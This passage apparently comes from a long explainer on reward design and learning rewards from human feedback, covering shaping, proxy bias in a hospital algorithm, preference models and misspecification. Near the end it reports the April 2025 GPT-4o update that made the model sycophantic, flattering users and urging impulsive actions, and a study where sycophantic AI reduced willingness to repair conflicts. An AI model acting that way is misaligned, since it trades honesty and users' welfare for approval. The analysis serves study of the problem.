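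Shi and Knox automate part of this work. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and assigns each variable a measurement cost. A reward accounts for a variable if it includes that variable or accounts for all of its direct causes. Suppose passenger discomfort depends only on harsh braking and cabin temperature. If a passenger survey costs 10 units and a sensor for each cause costs 1, the two sensors can replace the survey. In a large diagram, the task is to find the cheapest set of variables that blocks every path from the root causes to the required variables. Computer scientists can do this with the same fast, exact algorithms they use to find the bottleneck in a network of pipes.

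The answer is only as accurate as the diagram. Knox and colleagues mention the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would themselves, even though the stop is safe. A survey would detect this fear, but the two sensors would not. The method also tends to move the reward from outcomes towards their causes, which can mean rewarding a way of doing the task instead of its outcome.

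### A plausible term that fails

For a self-driving car, progress towards the destination seems an obvious thing to reward. Knox and colleagues consider paying the car at each step for the share of the route it has just covered:

$$\frac{\text{route left before the step}-\text{route left after the step}}{\text{route length at the start}}$$

These rewards add up to 1 over a completed trip. Suppose one ride service always drops its passengers halfway, so it earns 0.5 per trip. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, so it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Both services score the same on this term, but almost anyone would rather have a ride cancelled than be left at the roadside halfway to work.

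The formula assumes that every kilometre of progress is worth the same, although most of the value usually comes on arrival. Rewarding only arrival would be too crude, because a drop-off one street away is nearly as good as the destination. Knox and colleagues suggest basing the term on how useful each drop-off point would be to the passenger, but this depends on information the car doesn't have, such as whether someone going to a pharmacy wants a snack or urgently needs medicine. A passenger could perhaps tell the car that a trip is important.

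### Rewarding outcomes and not methods

Two standard textbooks, one on artificial intelligence and one on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward what they want to achieve, not how they think the system should achieve it. Designers often ignore this advice. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed rewarded methods, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits can be dangerous. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

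A fuel penalty doesn't have the same fault, even though it discourages accelerating out of danger, because fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, avoiding a crash is worth far more than the petrol, and any trade between the two improves the overall result. But nobody values staying in the centre of the lane for its own sake, so a system that gives up something valuable to stay there has done worse.

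Designers reward methods because learning from outcomes alone can be very slow. A car that learns only whether it arrived gets one piece of information per trip and may never arrive by chance. Extra rewards that guide learning are called shaping rewards, and they are safe in the technical sense if the best policies are the same with and without them. The best-known way to guarantee this is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

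$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, the intermediate terms cancel and the additions come to $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gets the same bonus, and the ranking cannot change.

This also explains the flaw in the original progress term, which let a car that stopped halfway keep the 0.5 it had earned. If the potential is the share of the route covered, with no discounting, that car still earns 0.5 on the way but loses it when the trip ends, and a car that arrives earns 1 and loses 1. The shaping still rewards progress during the trip, but only the separate reward for the outcome determines which trip has the higher total.

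Another option is to use shaping only temporarily. A car that faces the full penalty for collisions from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This is reasonable in a simulator but not on a public road, where the early collisions would be real.

### When health spending stood in for medical need

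A well-documented failure of a proxy comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that chose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The program made predictions and did not learn by reinforcement, but its makers faced the same problem as a reward designer, because it would learn to match whatever quantity they trained it on. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but they trained it to predict the next year's medical spending.

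The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

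The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But hospitals spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, as well as mistrust of doctors and doctors' own bias. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and a developer who checked only its accuracy would have missed the problem.

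To see how much the choice of target mattered, the team trained three new models the same way on different targets and looked at the patients each model ranked above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
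| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three would have seemed reasonable to a developer, and each predicted the others' targets fairly well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Human review did little to correct the original program. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each level of the score.

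The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the spending target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

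*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model an extra input can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of what the proxy stands for. Suppose two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives far from any hospital. Because care is harder for her to reach, she was probably sicker to run up the same bills, and she will probably spend less next year. A model that includes distance will predict her spending better but rank her need lower, when it is probably higher. The paper recommends leaving out an input if, given the other inputs, it is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite ways. Designers can rarely check this from data, since they usually have no record of the true outcome, so they have to understand how the proxy comes about.

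### Fitting the weights by asking for comparisons

After choosing the terms, the designer has to decide how much each one counts, usually by trial and error. Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards in eight driving publications were designed. In all eight, the designers had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the car drove acceptably. Shi and Knox instead ask a series of "would you rather" questions, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

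Suppose Ruth's reward has only two terms, the hours her blood sugar spends in range and the nights without an alarm, with weights $w_h$ and $w_n$. Put $w_h$ on the horizontal axis of a graph and $w_n$ on the vertical axis, so that each choice of weights is an arrow from the origin. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only the arrow's direction matters. If both weights are positive, the arrow lies somewhere in the quarter circle between 0°, where only hours count, and 90°, where only quiet nights count. When Ruth prefers one week to another, her answer means that

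$$w_h\,\Delta h+w_n\,\Delta n\ge 0$$

where $\Delta h$ and $\Delta n$ are the extra hours and extra quiet nights in the week she chose, negative if it has fewer. The boundary of this condition is a straight line through the origin, and her answer rules out every arrow on one side of it.

The app might begin by asking whether she would rather have one more hour in range or one more quiet night. She picks the night, so $w_n\ge w_h$, which rules out angles below 45°. Next she prefers 12 more hours to 5 more quiet nights, so a night is worth at most 2.4 hours, which rules out angles above 67°. She then prefers 2 more quiet nights to 3 more hours, so a night is worth at least 1.5 hours and the arrow must be above 56°. After three answers, the range of possible angles has narrowed from 90° to 11°. The designer could now choose a direction near the middle, with weights of about 1 for hours and 1.9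 for nights, or ask more questions.

With three terms, the possible directions form a patch on a sphere, and each answer removes part of it. The number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of terms but only with the logarithm of the precision, so a very precise answer takes few extra questions. This efficiency depends on inventing the weeks that Ruth compares, because recorded weeks might never include the trade that would cut the remaining region in half.

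Shi and Knox also point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because every question concerns weights that earlier answers left open. This means a mistaken answer can go unnoticed. Suppose a quiet night is worth half an hour to Ruth, but she taps the wrong button on the first question. The app then permanently rules out the correct weights. She will favour the hours in every later question, and the estimate will settle at one hour per night without any sign of an error. Users do make such slips, but the paper is theoretical and includes no trial with them. A designer could repeat some early questions or watch for answers that all push the estimate towards the same edge.

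### What a single number assumes

Asking for comparisons can find the right weights only if they exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds for a person's preferences exactly when those preferences meet five conditions, provided the discount may vary from one event to another.

| Condition | What it requires | How Ruth might break it |
|---|---|---|
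| Completeness | Of any two prospects, she prefers one or rates them equal | She cannot rank her own health against her grandson's sleep |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | Her preferences among three blood sugar targets go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which she prefers | She prefers a new dose to the old one, but changes her mind if both come with the same chance of a hospital stay |
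| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | She accepts no chance of a coma, however small |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event | A second alarm in one night bothers her more than the first |

Psychologists have long shown that people's choices violate conditions like these. The paper replies that a person's goals may be consistent even if her behaviour is not. This is a reasonable philosophical point, but it doesn't help a designer who can learn only from Ruth's choices.

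The last condition causes trouble because a standard reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the present step and not on what came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can capture some simple tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Ruth, for example, might be happy with reminders every morning or every evening but dislike a mixture. Suppose the app's state records only the day of the week. To make both routines optimal, the reward must make morning and evening reminders equally good every day. But then a mixture she dislikes, such as morning on Monday and evening on Tuesday, is optimal too.

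Adding yesterday's choice to the state fixes this, because the reward can then penalise a switch. Noticing the problem is harder. Abel and colleagues provide fast algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists, but these need a complete model of a small environment. They also tested random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting some tasks had no matching reward. Other tasks had a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward worked in all of them. A team that designs a reward for one hospital therefore cannot assume that it will express the same goal in another.

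More information in the state does not help if Ruth refuses to make a trade, or if she cannot rank her own health against her grandson's sleep. Being unable to rank them is different from rating them equal. If she rated them equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better kidney test, would settle the choice. If she cannot rank them, she may be just as undecided after the improvement. When a questionnaire requires an answer anyway, the designer will fit a weight to a trade that she never accepted.

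### Pricing everything or keeping the goals separate

One way to combine unlike things is to express them all in money. Knox and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars, where the reward would be the expected net gain to everyone affected, based on what people would pay for each outcome. The terms then add up without further weights. Deaths can be included too, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not for any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

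This partly answers people who say they would never trade safety for money, since most of them accept small risks for convenience whenever they drive to a restaurant. Stating such a price openly is better than hiding it in a weight. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If a rich patient would pay $200 for a quiet night and a poor one $5, a reward in dollars treats the rich patient's sleep as forty times as valuable. The hospital program had a related fault, because it measured need by spending, which partly reflected access to care. Using one price for everybody avoids this bias, but someone has to choose it.

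Multi-objective methods keep the goals separate instead. The system learns a set of policies that balance the goals differently, and someone chooses among them later. Knox and colleagues consider this useful when the exchange rates between goals change, as when a rise in petrol prices makes fuel more important. Ruth could look at three or four realistic plans and pick one, which is probably easier than answering abstract questions about weights. She would still have to choose, though, because the app can follow only one plan at a time.

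Separate rewards can also express preferences that a single number cannot. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that mathematicians have dropped the continuity condition to allow rewards with several dimensions. One version ranks goals strictly, so that the app compares two plans by their risk of a severe low and uses sleep only to break ties. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so sleep would almost never affect the choice. Designers usually want a less strict rule, such as a limit on the risk, with ordinary trade-offs allowed below it.

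### Specifying a reward without running the system

Many methods for learning a reward require running the system, showing people what it did, and asking which behaviour was better. That is hard to justify with insulin, because a useful comparison needs examples of bad dosing. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) offers an alternative called EARS, which resembles Shi and Knox's procedure but uses language models for much of the work. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, keep the aims that can be measured with the available data, and write each one as a short piece of code. They also guess the lowest and highest total each term could reach.

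EARS then generates outcomes by picking totals at random within those ranges. For a pandemic, it might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. It selects the pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank most differently. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two terms, which makes them easier to compare. A human or automated labeler marks the better outcome, and EARS fits the weights to these labels.

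Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and self-driving vehicles on a highway. In each domain, they took two existing reward functions as targets and measured how closely the new reward's ranking of 500 trajectories matched each target's. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With 2,000 simulated, somewhat noisy comparisons, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin targets. It needed far fewer comparisons than a standard method that learned from real trajectories. Its insulin scores depended heavily on the choice of terms, falling from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07 when it used the simulator's raw variables instead of the terms from the conversation.

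Asking a language model to compare outcomes can work better than asking it to write the whole reward. For the insulin target that puts health risks first, EARS scored 0.85 when a model read a realistic description of the goal and only compared pairs of outcomes. Rewards that a model wrote directly scored 0.27 with the same description, 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the target's own code. These last three scores are averages of three runs each, and they vary too much to show a real difference between the levels of detail. Language models, like people, may find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to write down the right weights. Detail helped direct prompting with an easy target, average traffic speed, where the score rose from 0.67 to 1.00, and EARS did worse than direct prompting on one traffic target. The experiments used Google's Gemini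 3, and newer models may be better at writing rewards directly.

The high scores also warrant caution. The simulated judge in the first test was fitted to the same 500 trajectories that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used for scoring, which probably inflated those results. No patients or doctors took part, and few patients would answer 2,000 questions. The paper does not establish whether people can judge invented outcomes that may be physically impossible.

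A high score also means only that the new reward agrees with the target, which may itself be a poor guide to what patients need. One of the insulin targets penalises low blood sugar, death and the cost of insulin, but has no penalty for high blood sugar unless the patient dies. A reward that matched it perfectly would therefore give no weight to the slow damage to Ruth's kidneys.

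## Learning the reward from people's choices and feedback

Designers often collect people's choices, ratings or actions and use an algorithm to find a reward function that would explain them, rather than choosing the reward's terms themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, people compare examples of behaviour and a system then trains on the reward learned from those comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm infers from people's actions what they were trying to achieve.

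With these methods, the designer doesn't have to write down what people value, but must assume how people's choices relate to their values. If Ruth dismisses an alarm, she may dislike it, be half asleep, or have checked her blood sugar a minute ago. The algorithm needs a model of human choice to infer from her tap what she wanted, and if that model is wrong, the algorithm can learn the wrong reward even from perfectly accurate records.

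### The Bradley-Terry model

The most common model for comparisons is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score $R$ and predicts that a person will choose A over B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose the health app shows Ruth two possible weeks. Week A has quieter nights and a score of 2, and week B has steadier readings and a score of 1. The scores differ by 1, so the model predicts that she will pick week A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent. If week A's score were 3 higher than week B's, the probability would be 95 per cent, and if the scores were equal, it would be 50 per cent.

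The algorithm learns the scores by finding the values that make Ruth's answers most probable. If she picks the quieter week in nine out of ten such comparisons, the best estimate of the difference in scores is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2.

Each part of the formula contains an assumption about Ruth. Giving every week one score assumes she can place sleep and blood sugar on a single scale. Using only the difference between two scores assumes nothing else affects her answer, such as which week appears first on the screen. The curve assumes her mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap between the scores widens. Applying the same curve to every answer assumes she is always equally careful. If the app pools answers from many patients, it also assumes they would all score the weeks as she does and answer with the same care.

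The algorithm therefore treats consistency as strength of feeling. A patient who feels exactly as Ruth does but taps at random on half the questions will pick the quieter week 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent of the time. The estimated difference falls to 0.85, and the app treats her as caring less than half as much as Ruth. This can also happen within one person's answers. If the questions about sleep come last, when Ruth is tired of answering, the app will put too little weight on her sleep.

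In Shi and Knox's procedure, one wrong tap can permanently rule out the correct weights. This model handles occasional mistakes well because it treats a wrong tap as an unlikely answer that later answers can outweigh. But if Ruth errs in the same direction every time, more answers only raise the probability the algorithm assigns to the wrong scores.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

In robotics and games, people usually compare short clips of behaviour, so the designer must also assume what they look for in a clip. Most RLHF research assumes that they respond to the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. When actions have certain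 outcomes, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[\text{partial return}(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that anyone could still achieve from state $s$. Both models use the same curve as Bradley-Terry, but with the partial return or the negative of the regret as the score.

One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves to safety with a scrape. Suppose a safe position is worth 10 points, an unavoidable crash is worth −90, and a scrape takes away 1 point. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and a regret of 10 − (0 − 90) = 100. The second has a partial return of −1. Its starting position was worth 9, because the best option was to take the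 scrape and reach safety, so its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. A partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, even though it ends with a crash unavoidable.

Insulin dosing could produce the same error. One clip might show perfect readings on an evening when Ruth has taken far too much insulin, while another shows a slightly low reading that she promptly treats with juice. The partial return is higher for the first clip because it ends before the severe low.

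To find out which model fits people's actual answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two on most moves. Participants first learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

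The team scored each model by its average prediction error, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean that guessing typically assigned a probability of 50 per cent to the answer a person chose, partial return 54 per cent and regret 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better driving, especially when there were few answers to learn from.

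Partial return has another weakness, which more data cannot fix. A bonus for every extra day of using the app can change which policy is best, but it raises the scores of any two weeks by the same amount. If Ruth only compares one week with another, we cannot tell from her answers whether the reward contains such a bonus. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward that makes the correct policies best.

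The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in medicine than in a van game. Ruth can tell whether she slept well, but perhaps not whether a dose was the best one available. When luck matters, she may also legitimately judge the outcome and the decision differently. Winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Because participants had learned the scoring in advance, the experiment could test only how people turn known values into answers, not what they value.

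### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

The designer could also keep the model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. In another, they taught participants to calculate one of these quantities, and in a further test they taught it in the delivery game and then asked about a different game. They also tried changing only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on partial return, and which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage answers based on regret. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten.

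| Change | Intended basis for answers | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach it | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then ask about another game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then ask about another game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
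| Reword the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column rests on visual comparison of performance curves, so it is weaker evidence than the column before it. The reward that got worse came from people who had learned to answer almost exactly as the partial return model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the information that such answers leave out. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people judge expected results significantly shifted their answers towards judging decisions instead, so designers cannot assume that a new wording will have the effect they intended.

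Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is plausible in the van game, where everyone had learned the same scoring and a clearer question removes an ambiguity. Ruth has no such scoring to go by, so if the app asks which of two weeks "reflects better decision-making", she may answer as she imagines her doctor would and leave out how much she hates the alarms. The app would then have made her answers fit the model but missed the preference it was supposed to learn.

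Rewording a question can correct the data by helping people say what they already think, but wording that tells them which considerations should matter changes their views, or at least what they report. A designer could check which has happened by showing participants the behaviour that results from their answers and asking, in neutral words, whether they want it.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

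People often fail to do what they want, so watching them may not be safer than asking them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and many different pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same policy.

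For example, suppose Ruth dismisses her reminder every night. At least four explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the app should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep more than a reading | She picks what she wants most | Stop the reminder |
| A reading more than sleep | She chooses badly when tired | Remind her earlier, or make checking easier |
| Neither | She taps out of habit | It makes no difference to her |
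| To be awake more than asleep | She always picks what she wants least | Keep waking her |

The last two are absurd, but they predict her taps exactly as well as the others. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They also show that whatever a system does on her behalf, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

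Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program for the habit explanation needs only a list of what Ruth does and a reward of zero. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite and always chooses what she wants least, takes little more than two minus signs. The sensible explanation has to describe when tiredness distorts her choices and by how much, which takes more code. They prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, citing evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree a lot about what is rational.

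People can understand one another, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a mistake. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and read his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. Both explanations fit her call, but most people would assume the first.

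For the app, a useful normative assumption might be that what Ruth says when rested is a better guide to her preferences than what she taps at midnight. No record of her taps could prove this reasonable assumption, so the team should state it openly and let her dispute it. Without any such assumption, a system can also mistake the effects of its own influence for people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that people really like the products.

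### How far a small error can spread

Since no model of human choice will be perfect, a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, a tiny departure from the assumed behaviour can throw the learned reward off by more than half the largest possible error, measured as a squared distance. But their proof needs a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

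The good answer requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of some outcome makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

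where $\theta^*$ stands for the true numbers in the reward, $\tilde\theta$ for the learned ones, and $D$ for the average gap between the real and assumed behaviour in the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ is larger when choices reveal the reward more sharply. Halving the gap in behaviour therefore halves the limit on the error. The assumption is not always true, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

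They then tested simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the model of the person was small. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play wrongly inferred where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate. This is encouraging, though the algorithm had to learn only one number, the position of the pad.

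Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure error by how differently two rewards rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. They object to using the distance between the rewards' numbers because two rewards made of tiny numbers can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite orders. They prove that the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the world.

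An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus the potential-based shaping term $0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ gives each state's potential, because both lead to the same behaviour. If Ruth's real factor is 0.99, the added terms no longer cancel. A state with a potential of 1,000 leaves an error of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points each time she enters it, and the error could be larger because the data don't limit the potential. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 in the factor is easy to make.

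Skalse and Abate note that, in the standard models, any mistake about how noisy a person's choices are overall is harmless, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. If Ruth is uniformly more careless than the model assumes, the ranking stays the same. The tired answers about sleep can change the ranking, because they shrink only one weight.

The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including ones with enormous hidden potentials, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single answer and test rewards with one unknown number. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their worst cases, provided that the limits don't exclude the true reward. Learning only the weights of a few well-chosen terms is therefore much safer than letting a large network learn any reward, unless the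 terms omit something that matters.

It also helps to guess correctly what kind of mistakes people make. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming people's errors are random did far more damage to the learned reward than the irrational behaviour itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. The algorithm infers that she doesn't much value the better one. If Ruth rarely thinks ten years ahead, it could wrongly infer that she doesn't much value her kidneys.

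A reward learned in one setting may also fail in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that several rewards can fit the same behaviour without causing trouble while the system stays in the environment where it learned, but they may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A reward learned while the app only gave advice that Ruth could ignore would therefore need fresh evidence before the app used it to control her pump.

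### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provided a well-known example of people approving of something that served them badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

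For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal was appealing because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

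Several changes to a reward can cause harm together even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.8. With 80 per cent of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.48. If three changes each move 20 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead. All three together reduce the primary signal's weight to 20 per cent, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.44.

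Before launch, the model's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

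The user test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. The testers' doubts were vague, but the testers were judging the behaviour by a standard other than whether users liked it.

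The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its launch even when the metrics are good.

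OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The change affected what a thumbs-up meant. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave her husband can judge only how the answer makes her feel, and the consequences may take years to appear.

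OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. The account is still strong evidence that a company can miss this kind of error even with several reward signals, user trials and expert reviewers.

### When approval and welfare come apart

Later experiments directly measured how sycophancy affects users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. They rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. But it also made them less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because its answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often.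 The effect was not confined to vulnerable or technologically naive users.

The ratings and the harm rose together, which is worrying for a reward designer. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these participants' preferences would score the sycophantic answers higher, and more ratings of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain. The ratings also came from only one side of the quarrel, not from the friend or partner who might have received an apology. However, the experiment measured what people intended to do, which is only a rough guide to whether they later made up.

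In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being rather than for approval of the next reply. People trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. Users would choose this mode themselves, which is meant to avoid paternalism. The designer would have to decide when to measure well-being, whose interests to include and what role the assistant should play.

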